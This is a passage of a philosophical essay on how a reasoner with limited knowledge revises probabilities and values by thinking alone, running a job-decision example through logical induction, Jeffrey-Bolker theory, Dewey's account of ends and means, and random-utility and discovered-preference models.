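The usual theory of probability gives no such account. It covers how to respond to an observation, but it assumes that a person already knows everything that follows logically from her beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the gap with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A proposition must be at least as probable as anything that entails it, so a perfect reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated a digit of π.

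Savage acknowledged in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate it to comply with his theory, even if the calculation cost more than she could win.

The statistician I. J. Good thought the theory should make room for such a person, and in 1950 he proposed a weaker standard of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. He later wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone. His favourite example was chess. The rules and the position on the board already determine the result of perfect play, so for an ideal reasoner the probability that White has a forced win is always 0 or 1. A human player may reasonably put it at 0.4, then notice after five minutes that the black king has no way out and raise it to 0.9, although no piece has moved.

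The value a chess player gives a move can change in the same way. Suppose she counts a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9. Taking a pawn with her queen looks like a gain of 1. If she looks one move further and sees that her opponent can then take the queen, the same move becomes a loss of 8. She cares about winning as much as before, but her evaluation has changed because she replaced a rough score for a position with scores for the positions that might follow it, as Dana did with the job.

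A chess player who looks far enough ahead reaches checkmate or a draw, and the rules fix the value of each, but Dana never reaches an outcome whose value is fixed like that. Good's idea makes it reasonable for both of them to change a probability by thinking, but it gives no general rule for how much a given piece of thinking should change it.

Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed a more definite change in his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. The standard axioms refer to what is logically possible, and Hacking replaced that with what is possible as far as the person knows. She must then give probability 1 only to the logical truths she recognises as logical truths, rather than to all of them, as the standard view requires. Similarly, the probabilities of two incompatible propositions must add up in the standard way only once she has realised that they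 are incompatible.

Hacking's change also weakens the Dutch book argument, the best-known argument for the standard axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. A bookmaker can construct one against anyone whose probabilities break the axioms. But if she breaks them only because she has missed some difficult logical fact, the bookmaker must know that fact to exploit her. He then wins because he knows more than she does, which doesn't show that she is irrational.

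Hacking wrote about probabilities, but his idea also applies to the averaging formula. Dana was not irrational to value the job at 70 at six o'clock, before supper, because she had not yet considered the division into staying and leaving. By ten she has considered it and can see that 70 does not fit with 0.6, 80 and 40, so to be rational she has to change at least one of the four numbers.

This account permits too much. Dana's 70 was acceptable under it, but 5 or 95 would have been too. A person who never thinks about anything will never notice a conflict, so she has nothing to correct under Hacking's axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues make a related complaint that proposals of this kind relax the usual constraint until the person has proved the implication, but do not say what probability she should have in the meantime.

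Daniel Garber extended Hacking's approach in the 1980s by treating "A entails B" as a proposition that a person can be unsure of and then learn. A logical discovery then counts as an unusual kind of evidence, and the person can respond to it by the ordinary rules. Jeffrey adopted and developed this treatment. Other philosophers keep the standard axioms as a description of ideal rationality. They would call Dana's 70 a blameless mistake.

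### Beliefs as market prices

"Logical Induction" sets a standard for the probabilities that a limited reasoner assigns to sentences before she has proofs. She assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slow but reliable process proves one theorem after another. Without waiting for the proofs, she should come to give high probabilities to sentences that the process will eventually prove and low ones to sentences that it will refute.

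The standard comes from a comparison with a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is her price for the share. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a probability of 50 per cent on a given day means that she will buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. A trader is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from her over time while risking only a limited sum. Running in polynomial time roughly means that the trader's daily work does not grow explosively as the days go by.

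This standard is weaker than demanding that nobody be able to make a Dutch book. It rules out only the books that a fairly simple program could find, so it allows for Hacking's point about the better-informed bookmaker, but a person who never thinks still fails it. The paper describes an algorithm and proves that it meets the standard.

A market of this kind needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. Logical induction therefore values a trader's holdings in every "propositionally consistent world", an assignment of true and false to sentences that does not contradict the theorems proved so far. An unprovable sentence can then keep a probability above 0, and the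 probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1. This matters for questions of value because nobody expects a proof of how good Dana's life in the other city would have been.

### What logical induction proves about expectations

A desirability is an average value and not a probability, so the results that bear on Dana are those about expectations. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, although the reasoner may not know which. The output of a long calculation is an example. They consider variables between 0 and 1 and define the reasoner's expectation of X on day n as

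E_n(X) = (1/n) × Σ P_n(X > i/n), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

On day 5, for instance, she looks at the probabilities that X is above 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If these are 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, her expectation is their average, 3.0 / 5 = 0.6. Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results would be simpler, but it could give an expectation above 1 if she hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value and gives high probabilities to several.

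A logical inductor's expectation of every such variable converges to a limit as the days go by. Its expectations also become linear. If Z = aX + bY is provable, then the difference between E_n(Z) and a × E_n(X) + b × E_n(Y) goes to zero.

Dana's numbers lacked linearity. Suppose she will take the job, and let V be a rating from 0 to 100 of how well it turns out. Imagine three contracts. The first pays £V in any case, the second pays £V only if she stays, and the third only if she leaves. Given her first figures, she should price them at £70, £48 (0.6 × 80) and £16 (0.4 × 40). A trader can buy the second and third from her for £64, sell her the first for £70, and keep £6 however things turn out.

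A logical inductor cannot keep making a mistake like this, because a simple program would keep collecting the £6. In the limit, its expectations for the parts must add up to its expectation for the whole. If the parts have positive probabilities, dividing by those probabilities gives Jeffrey's formula. So a certain kind of limited reasoner that starts out as incoherent as Dana provably ends up obeying the averaging axiom. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of its own researchers' work, describes a logical inductor's beliefs as perfectly consistent in the limit.

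Another result concerns the reasoner's view of her own later opinions. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an explanatory page, expresses it as

E_now(X) = E_now(E_future(X)).

Dana's present expectation of X equals her present expectation of her future expectation of X. For logical inductors, this holds approximately and in the long run. If Dana could foresee that an evening's thought would lower her estimate to 58, she should lower it to 58 now. She may still expect to change her mind, as long as she can't predict the direction. If she thinks she is equally likely to end the evening at 82 or at 58, her estimate beforehand should be 70, and ending at 58 doesn't show that she was careless.

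She can also use the equation to check her evaluations. If her records show that thinking overnight nearly always lowers her figure, her first evaluations are too high, and she should lower the next one before she starts thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error on a series of quantities shrinks to zero, provided that each quantity is mathematically determined and the inductor can learn the earlier answers before estimating the next. Without that feedback, they prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, though it may move away in between.

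Dana gets poor feedback on her estimates. She learns how a job turns out only if she takes it, and even then she gets no number to compare with her estimate.

The theorems also cover only bounded quantities, so they do not apply to a person for whom there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. They describe what happens eventually, without giving a date. *Logical Induction* uses "in a timely manner" to mean that for any margin of error there is a day after which a logical inductor stays within that margin, and it adds that this day may be a very long way off. A trader who takes £6 from Dana once has not made unlimited profits, so a reasoner can make Dana's mistake on any finite number of evenings and still count as a logical inductor. The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not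 decide what to think about.

It is also uncertain how much of Dana's thinking the theory describes. She can multiply 0.6 by 80 by deduction, but she did not deduce from anything she had written down that life with an unemployed partner would be worth 50 to her. To treat that realisation as logical induction, we have to assume that her value judgements come from some other source, much as theorems come from the slow process that proves them.

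### Re-estimating a value by repeated division

Demski accepts that supposition. In the discussion of his post against utility functions, he describes how a person could re-estimate the value of an event. The person breaks the event into pieces, estimates the probability and value of each piece, and combines them by Jeffrey's formula. Then she does the same to the pieces. Dana did two rounds of this procedure.

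He offers it partly as an answer to Savage's problem of small worlds. He agrees that people reason in small worlds, but thinks a theory should also explain how they enlarge one that turns out to be too small, and how the small worlds they use for related decisions fit together. In Savage's theory the enlarged problem is a different problem, whereas in Jeffrey's, "taking the job" is the same proposition before and after Dana divides it, and the formula determines how its value must relate to the values of the parts.

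Demski compares the procedure to dynamic programming, a method for calculating the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Chess programmers have used it to solve endgames with only a few pieces. They start from the checkmate positions, mark the positions that lead to those in one move, and keep working backwards. Engineers and computer scientists also use the method for processes that never end, usually counting later rewards for less. If a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay, every round of recalculation shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, and after 22 rounds less than a tenth of the original error remains.

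Neither guarantee applies to Dana. She has no final positions with known values, and the probabilities in Jeffrey's formula add up to 1, so nothing shrinks an error as it passes from the parts to the whole. If she rates each of her three sequels 10 points too high, her rating of the job will also be 10 points too high. Dividing the job further will help only if she judges the smaller pieces more accurately.

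If the errors are independent, averaging reduces them. With a typical error of 10 points on each of the three values, and weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the typical error of the total is 10 × √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16), or about 5.8. But errors in judging one's own future are unlikely to be independent, since a cheerful mood, for example, would raise all three values. Errors in the probabilities also affect the total. If the true chance of staying is 0.7 rather than 0.6, the job is worth 61. Finally, her estimates can only be wrong if there is a correct value, and on the open-ended view there is none.

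Demski acknowledges that the procedure still needs an account of where the information originally comes from. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, used rough evaluations of unfinished games, but it learned them from finished games, where the rules determine who won. For human values, Demski suggests a market like the one in logical induction, with shares in how good things turn out to be. The shares can pay out a little at a time if the world supplies rewards. Without rewards, they still have prices, as collectors' items do, and trading still brings the prices of related shares into line with one another.

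The proofs cover parts of this proposal. Under Jeffrey's formula, a coherent person gets the same value from every division. If the value of the job counts as a logically uncertain variable with known bounds, the theorems about convergence and linearity apply to a logical inductor's expectation of it. Nobody has proved that a person who follows Demski's procedure will approach either result. Two people could start with the same opinions, divide the job differently and stop after an evening with different values, and no theorem limits how far apart those values might be. Demski hopes to limit how much such a reasoner can lose through her mistakes, but he concedes that this is harder for values than for beliefs. The critical review of his post interprets him as believing that logical induction can supply a complete theory, and objects that he has not shown this.

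The formula also doesn't stop Dana's figure from changing repeatedly. If she divides the job again the next day, she might get 66, and the day after that 51, because each new piece needs a first evaluation, which can lie anywhere on her scale. A person's expectations might keep swinging like this forever if all she does is keep dividing, although a logical inductor's cannot.

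## Whether values change or only beliefs about what follows

A critic of the argument from further effects can use the forecast view as an objection and say that Dana changed her mind only about the future.

### The objection from complete histories

The critic's reasoning has three premises:

1. Dana has a utility for each complete history, meaning each full account of how everything she cares about turns out.
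2. The value of taking the job is the average utility of the histories in which she takes it, weighted by their probabilities.
3. An evening's thought does not change her utilities for complete histories.
4. So if the value of the job fell from 70 to 58, only her probabilities changed.

The conclusion follows because a weighted average can change only if the weights or the quantities being averaged change. The account also fits Dana's figures. Suppose for simplicity that the four histories she distinguished by the end of the evening are complete, meaning that they include everything that matters to her.

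| History | Utility | Probability behind the 70 | Probability behind the 64 | Probability behind the 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay and her partner finds work | 90 | 0.5625 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| They stay and her partner finds none | 50 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| They leave and her partner gives up work | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| They leave and her partner had found none | 50 | 0.1875 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

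The utilities never change. Dana's evaluation fell from 70 to 64 because she lowered the chance of staying from 75 to 60 per cent. In the table, it falls from 64 to 58 because she lowers the chance that her partner finds work if they stay from 75 to 50 per cent, although she had seemed to be lowering the value of staying from 80 to 70.

But Dana never held the probabilities used to explain her answer of 70, because at six o'clock she had not thought about her partner's work. A theorist has to calculate them backwards from her answer, and any probabilities that make the first history 50 percentage points more likely than the third also give 70. The theorist could instead keep the last column of probabilities throughout and get 70 by saying that at six Dana gave the first two histories utilities of 100 and 80. Both accounts fit her three answers, so the critic needs some other reason to believe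 premise 3.

A critic who says that only beliefs about what follows have changed must still accept that the value of taking the job changed, and so did the value of staying. The same is true of nearly anything a person might call an outcome. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) makes this point about one of Savage's examples, a refreshing swim with friends, whose value depends on how likely the swimmer thinks she is to get cramp. Broome considers complete possible worlds plausible exceptions, but nobody has ever chosen between them. The critic therefore accepts that the values of outcomes change as further effects are considered, at least in every decision people actually face, and disputes only whether the person's underlying values change too.

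### Pace, Demski and Kosoy on what changes

In a long argument about this in the comments under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Ben Pace described choosing between a video game with a friend, some work with a colleague, and playing the piano. The game did not appeal to him much, but he could imagine it becoming more attractive if he and his friend solved problems together instead of his friend watching and getting bored. To Pace this felt like learning which events he could reach, not like changing how much he valued them. A real change of values would be much odder, such as picturing himself happily solving problems with his friend and finding that this was now somehow bad.

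Pace described even some of his moral changes this way. He came to care about the far future through a novel in which a character imagines later civilisations. After that, the far future felt like somewhere people could really get to. Other people say they came to care about it because studying population ethics changed their values.

Alex Mennen, another commenter, answered that such shifts are changes in probability. On his account, the good version of the game was always a possible outcome, and Pace had only come to think it more or less likely. Pace accepted this. His report is one person's introspection, but it suggests that revising a valuation can feel like learning a fact, as the critic would expect. It gives less support to premise 1. Pace also wrote that he finds no second step in which he applies a utility function to what he has pictured. This is compatible with Mennen's view,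 since people may average without noticing. But if they do, introspection is no evidence for the utilities either.

In a later exchange with a different commenter, Demski argued that there is no complete history to assign a utility to. Whatever world a person imagines, she can add some fact that it left open. People learned about atoms and quarks and added them to their picture of the world without necessarily changing the rest of it. Adding "and there is nothing else" doesn't complete the picture either, because that is one more proposition about the world.

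Mennen had already answered a similar complaint by arguing that a person can understand the function x² without picturing every real number, so she might also have a utility function over outcomes she has never pictured individually. The commenter Demski was replying to, zulupineapple, argued instead that someone who cares only whether a button gets pressed needs just two outcomes, pressed and not pressed, however detailed the rest of the world is. New facts can change her probabilities but not her utilities. Demski objected that this was no longer the view he had attacked, in which utility is a function of the whole world.

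It is still a good defence of premise 1, which requires only a full account of what Dana cares about. She can always add more details to a history, but it counts as complete once none of the remaining details matters to her. Samet and Schmeidler (2022) construct a model of this kind in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether it accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. An event is an outcome for her if no added detail would make it better or worse. "The journal asks for a revision" is therefore an outcome, but "Alice is the editor handling the paper" is not, because Eve would value it differently if she also learned that Alice wanted a revision.

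Bolker's axioms require that Eve can divide every event further by adding details, but not that she cares about those details. She still has three outcomes with fixed utilities, so assuming that events can always be divided leaves room for outcomes whose value is independent of a person's beliefs, contrary to what Broome thought.

The disagreement, then, is about whether the list of things Dana cares about is ever complete. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the critical review of Demski's post, thinks that for an ideal agent it is. In her view, utility should depend on the world as described in the concepts the agent cares about. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, perhaps with vague boundaries, and she can learn from physics what people are made of without gaining anything new to value.

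Demski doubts that people have one fixed set of such concepts. He imagines an economist's outlook, in which only individuals have utility and they value only their own pleasure, and a hippie's outlook, in which people and things have good or bad energy. Someone who finds merit in both must do philosophical work to combine them, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends. Kosoy asked why anyone would want to reconcile the two. Her theory is about ideal agents. Human preferences, she wrote, are only partly coherent and change over time, and we have to learn how they change by studying people because we cannot derive it from principles of rationality. So although Kosoy defends utility functions, her view does not help the critic defend premise 3 for people like Dana.

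She argues in her review that, to complete the case for Jeffrey's framework, its defenders would also have to specify the language in which agents form propositions and prove that agents who follow the theory do well as a result. She adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that replaces ordinary expectations with a different kind, can handle an agent whose physics changes and still keep a utility function, though it has its own drawbacks. Demski later agreed that his post had not made much of a case against utility functions. He thought it had shown only that an alternative exists and may be more useful.

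### Translating between the two frameworks

If every set of Jeffrey's values came from some utility function on complete histories, the critic could always supply the histories afterwards. Mathematicians know a good deal about when values can come from such a function.

Anyone with probabilities and utilities for complete histories can value each event at the probability-weighted average utility of the histories in which it occurs, and the results will obey Jeffrey's formula. Bolker's axioms also require every event to be divisible, which fails if there are only finitely many histories, but Demski cites a generalisation by Zoltan Domotor that relaxes this requirement.

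To go the other way, we start with a person's probabilities and values for events and look for a utility function on histories that would produce them. Demski had heard that this was possible with "ultrafilters", and hence without an explicit construction, but he had not been able to find out how. Samet and Schmeidler sketch a route in their introduction:

1. Turn the propositions into sets of points. By a theorem that Marshall Stone published in 1936, this is always possible. Each point amounts to a consistent set of yes-or-no answers to every proposition the person can consider, which is as close to a complete history as her language allows. Such a point is an ultrafilter, and the general proof that enough of them exist gives no recipe for finding one.
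2. Multiply the desirability of each event by its probability. The result is the total utility that the event contributes, and for events that cannot happen together these totals simply add up.
3. Divide total utility by probability at each point, much as a physicist gets the density of a material at a point from mass and volume. A standard result, the Radon–Nikodym theorem, gives the conditions under which such a density exists.

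The density is the utility function, but it does not settle the utility of any particular history. If the person can keep dividing every event into smaller ones forever, each single history has probability zero, so we could change its utility from 90 to 10 without affecting the value of any event. Only averages over groups of histories with positive probability are fixed, and these averages are the event values we started with.

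It may also be impossible to calculate the function. Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch (2011), in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative*, study whether a computer can find such a density from the two quantities it relates. Much as in the example of Dana's evening, they approximate the density by dividing the space into pieces, giving every point in a piece the average value for that piece, and then dividing more finely. The approximations get as close to the density as one likes, but no general method can determine how finely to divide the space to come within a given margin.

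In some settings, the problem can be proved to be exactly as hard as predicting which whole numbers a machine will print if it runs forever, which no computer can do. If the machine has not printed 17 yet, it may still do so later. It follows that the two quantities can both be computable even when their density is not.

Demski had made a similar conjecture about values, that an agent might be able to compute the value of every event she considers even though no computable utility function on worlds would yield those values. Hoyrup and colleagues do not discuss preferences, and it would take further work to show that their hard cases satisfy all of Bolker's axioms. Their theorem also leaves many cases in which the density is easy to find. Kosoy pointed out that the values of events can be uncomputable too, at least when they depend on an endless future.

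So the critic can usually add complete histories to Jeffrey's theory. But an open-ended theorist can accept the same mathematics and say that the utility function summarises Dana's evaluations of events rather than being their source.

### Preferences about impossible gambles

The critic still has to explain what it means for Dana to have a utility for a history she has never thought about. The usual answer is that her utility consists in the preferences she would have among gambles whose prizes are such histories. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) object to theories that rely on such preferences in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*.

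They propose that a theory should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about what she herself will do, and should not make her rank things she is sure cannot happen. They argue that Savage's theory meets neither requirement. It gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts. And because every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act, she must have preferences about an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it stays dry. In Jeffrey's theory, she can have probabilities for her own acts and leave out whatever she considers impossible.

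Much of this complaint goes back to Bolker and Jeffrey. Broome gives a milder example, a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot change the weather, so a person who ranks the gamble has to imagine a world with different causes. The trouble is worse when the prizes are complete histories, because a complete history already settles whether anyone tossed the coin and how it landed. A history in which it landed heads therefore cannot be the prize for tails.

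Supporters of Savage have some answers. Gaifman and Liu's version, with two constant outcomes, removes many of the impossible acts, though an agent must still rank bets that pay those two outcomes on any event. One reader of Herrmann and colleagues' post pointed out that an analyst can interpret "state" and "act" broadly enough for Savage's theory to include propositions about the agent's own choices. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign a probability to doing it. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that a deliberating agent can, and that this causes difficulties for theorems in Savage's style.

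Leaving out the impossible also has a drawback. Once Dana is certain she will turn the job down, Jeffrey's theory does not assign a value to taking it, although people often judge options they have ruled out. Herrmann and colleagues reply that many such judgements are really about the future. A person who finds that the other room held the $100 and says she should have gone in there is learning how to choose next time. They admit this does not account for every case.

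### Dewey on ends and means

The American philosopher John Dewey went further than Demski, who doubts that people can ever finish describing the things that carry their ultimate values. Dewey doubted that people have ultimate values of the sort the critic needs. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people form an aim partly by working out what it would take to achieve it, rather than starting with ends whose values are already settled and then looking for means to them. They may change or abandon the aim when they see what they would have to do or give up. Once they have achieved it, it becomes a condition of whatever happens next, so they have to judge it as a means too.

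Dewey illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb. A house with pigs inside burns down by accident. People searching the ruins touch the roasted pigs, cool their burnt fingers in their mouths, and find the taste delicious. After that, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey remarked that this would not be absurd if an end had its value quite apart from the means. The villagers get the roast pork they want, and their method looks ridiculous only to someone who judges the meal together with the burnt house and compares it with other ways of cooking a pig.

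The critic can explain the story without any change in utilities. Suppose a villager assigns a utility of 5 to the taste of roast pork and −100 to losing a house. A history with pork and a burnt house then has a utility of −95, and one with pork from an oven has a utility of 5 minus the value of the firewood. Both utilities were the same before anyone thought of an oven. The story shows, as the critic argued, that "we eat roast pork" is not a complete history.

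Many philosophers would add that a thing can be valuable in itself and still not be worth what it takes to get it. Hume observed that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. G. E. Moore proposed judging what a thing is worth in itself by imagining that it existed alone. By that test, the taste of pork keeps its value even if houses burn to produce it. Dewey's own argument seems to depend on intrinsic value too. The villagers count a burnt house as a loss because they need shelter, and they need shelter because they mind being cold and wet. At some point they reach something they mind for its own sake.

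Dewey accepted that people enjoy the taste of a meal immediately, but he denied that this enjoyment gives the taste a value independent of everything else. Someone who remembers what the meal cost may enjoy it less. The critic will answer that enjoying a meal while troubled by its cost is a different experience from enjoying it untroubled, and that the two experiences can have different fixed utilities.

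Dewey's account does better when someone stops wanting a thing for its own sake. Suppose Dana had always wanted a senior title for itself as well as for the money. During the evening she thinks about what her friends did to get theirs, and by ten o'clock the title no longer attracts her. The critic can allow that one of her basic desires has changed, which means giving up premise 3 in this case. Or the critic can insist that she never wanted the title for itself and only expected it to bring something else. That may sometimes be true, but a critic who says it every time makes premise 3 impossible to refute and therefore uninformative about Dana.

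### When both descriptions fit the same choices

Samet and Schmeidler's example of Eve, who is waiting for an editor's decision on a paper, offers a test of whether a change of belief can always be told apart from a change of value. On Monday she thinks acceptance, revision and rejection are equally likely, and gives them utilities of 100, 50 and 0. News that the editor's decision is final, meaning either acceptance or rejection, would therefore be worth 50 to her, the same as news of a revision. That evening she thinks about what a revision would involve, and on Tuesday she would rather hear that the decision is final.

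One explanation is that her utilities are the same but her beliefs have changed, so that she now gives acceptance a probability of 6/11, revision 3/11 and rejection 2/11. Another is that she still gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 but now values a revision at only 25.

| News | Monday | Tuesday, if her beliefs changed | Tuesday, if her values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
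| Accepted or revision | 75 | 83 | 63 |
| Accepted or rejected | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| No news yet | 50 | 68 | 42 |
| Revision | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Revision or rejected | 25 | 30 | 13 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the two Tuesday columns differ, but their order is the same. The order is also the same for every other event, such as Alice handling the paper. If V is the value of an event on the second explanation, its value on the first is 300V / (100 + 2V), which rises whenever V does. So if Eve could choose which of two events would happen, both explanations would always predict the same choice.

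Samet and Schmeidler give a similar example, in which two different combinations of beliefs and utilities rank all events the same way. Bolker had proved that such combinations generally exist in Jeffrey's theory, except when a person's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

A gamble would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose Eve could exchange a guaranteed revision for a 30 per cent chance of acceptance and a 70 per cent chance of rejection. She should agree if a revision is worth 25 to her and refuse if it is worth 50. But no lottery controls the editor's decision, so the gamble is impossible, and Herrmann and colleagues would not ask her to rank impossible gambles. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains that other theories determine beliefs and utilities more precisely because they use preferences about such gambles. Jeffrey's theory excludes them, so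 it lacks the evidence that would tell a change of belief from a change of value.

If a preference is only a pattern of choice, and Eve chooses only among events she thinks possible, there is nothing to disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices. On that view the explanations differ, because they attribute different beliefs to Eve, and someone could ask her how likely she thinks a rejection is.

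Whether Eve's Tuesday ranking came from her beliefs or her values matters to anyone who wants to help her. Broome discusses a proposal that governments should respect what people want without having to share their beliefs about what is likely. An adviser who follows this proposal and knows that the journal rejects a third of its papers can correct Eve's ranking only if it came from her beliefs.

Suppose Dana's friend knows that three in four partners who stay in the new city find work there. On the forecast view, she can replace the even chance in Dana's calculation with that figure and tell Dana that the job is worth 64 to her. On the open-ended view, she can give Dana the figure but cannot finish the calculation for her, because Dana may no longer value the pieces at 90 and 50 once she has thought about it.

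## The rival explanation: a fixed utility reported with error

The report-error view holds that Dana's 70 and 58 are the same fixed utility plus random error. It is a serious rival to the argument from further effects, because people often answer the same question differently when they have thought of nothing new. In an experiment that the economists John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, 80 people chose between the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two different days and changed about a quarter of their answers. The lotteries paid simple sums of money, so few people probably thought of further effects of winning them between the two days.

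### Random comparisons and random utility

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each specimen sets off a process in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next. The observer judges one specimen better than another if it happens to produce the higher value at that moment.

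Suppose specimen A produces a value of 60 on average and specimen B produces 50, and each varies independently with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10. The difference between them averages 10, with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14, so the observer will judge A better about 76 per cent of the time. Thurstone, conversely, inferred the distances between specimens from the percentages.

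Economists adapted the idea to choices. Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone and on two later theorists, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility u plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts follow a certain bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

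P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/s)),

where s measures the size of the random parts. This is the logit formula. Suppose taking the job is worth 64 to Dana, staying where she is is worth 60, and s is 5. She then accepts with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the job were worth 80, the probability would be 0.98, and if it were worth 60 it would be exactly a half.

The formula implies that people contradict themselves mostly when the options are close. With a probability of 0.69, Dana would give different answers on two separate days 43 per cent of the time, and with a probability of 0.98 only about 4 per cent. Hey and Orme's figure of a quarter lies between these. If all their pairs had been equally hard and the errors independent, people would have picked the lottery they liked less about 15 per cent of the time.

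Hey and Orme also fitted expected utility and several more elaborate theories to each person's answers, adding a random error to each comparison. For many people, the elaborate theories did not fit significantly better than expected utility. Hey and Orme suggested that economists might learn more by studying the error than by inventing further alternatives. Starmer (2000) pointed out in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* that the evidence can also be interpreted in other ways.

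None of these models requires the random part to be a mistake. Thurstone held in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that such judgements have no objective standard of correctness, so his percentages were of similar judgements, not correct ones. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he warned against confusing the spread he described with ordinary errors of observation. McFadden's random part covers differences of taste between people, so a commuter who takes the bus when most people in her position drive may simply like buses. The logit formula could therefore fit Dana's choices perfectly without showing that the job is really worth 64 to her. To get from the formula to the report-error view, we must also assume that the fixed part is her true utility and that departures from it are errors.

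### Preferences discovered through practice

The economist Charles Plott made that further assumption explicit in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis" as the view that each person has coherent and stable preferences, which her choices may not reveal at first because various biases affect her in unfamiliar tasks. With enough practice and enough at stake, her considered choices come to reflect what she preferred all along.

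Suppose someone bids for a mug in an unusual kind of auction. She bids too much in the first round, regrets it, and bids less in the second. After ten rounds she bids £4 every time. Plott would say the mug was worth £4 to her from the start. His view differs from the simple report-error view because her early bids are all too high and the errors shrink with practice.

She may have learned two things in those rounds. *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, distinguishes learning about objective circumstances, such as how the auction works, from learning one's own tastes. Learning the auction's rules only helps her express a value she already has, but learning her own tastes is harder to classify. If she finds out in round five that she enjoys drinking from a heavy mug, Plott can say she discovered a preference, and a defender of the forecast view can say she corrected a prediction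 about how much she would enjoy it.

The hypothesis matters in practice because governments use surveys to value things that nobody buys, such as a cleaner river. People's answers to these surveys often violate standard theory. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) discusses the interpretation that these violations are errors in stated preferences and leave the theory intact. If that is right, better surveys might remove the errors.

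The hypothesis also seems to protect expected utility from contrary evidence, as Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) observe in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, because a defender can always reply that the subjects had too little chance to learn. They argued for experiments that control for this, and Sugden reports that violations of expected utility often persisted after repeated, paid practice in the tests he and his colleagues ran.

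Plott's hypothesis mostly doesn't apply to Dana's case anyway. She will accept this job at most once, and imagining it for an evening gives her none of the feedback that people get from ten rounds of an auction.

### Does the view need an inner rational agent?

In their influential paper *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) ask what the supposed true preferences are. They mainly criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and advise governments to satisfy the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned properly. They argue that this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell accounts for the mistakes, but nobody explains how the agent forms its preferences or why they should be consistent.

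In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug as a gift asked for a median of $7.12 to give it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Independent random errors cannot explain this difference, because they would cancel out across a group. Someone who believes in one fixed value has to say that at least one of the two questions biases people's answers, and the figures don't show which.

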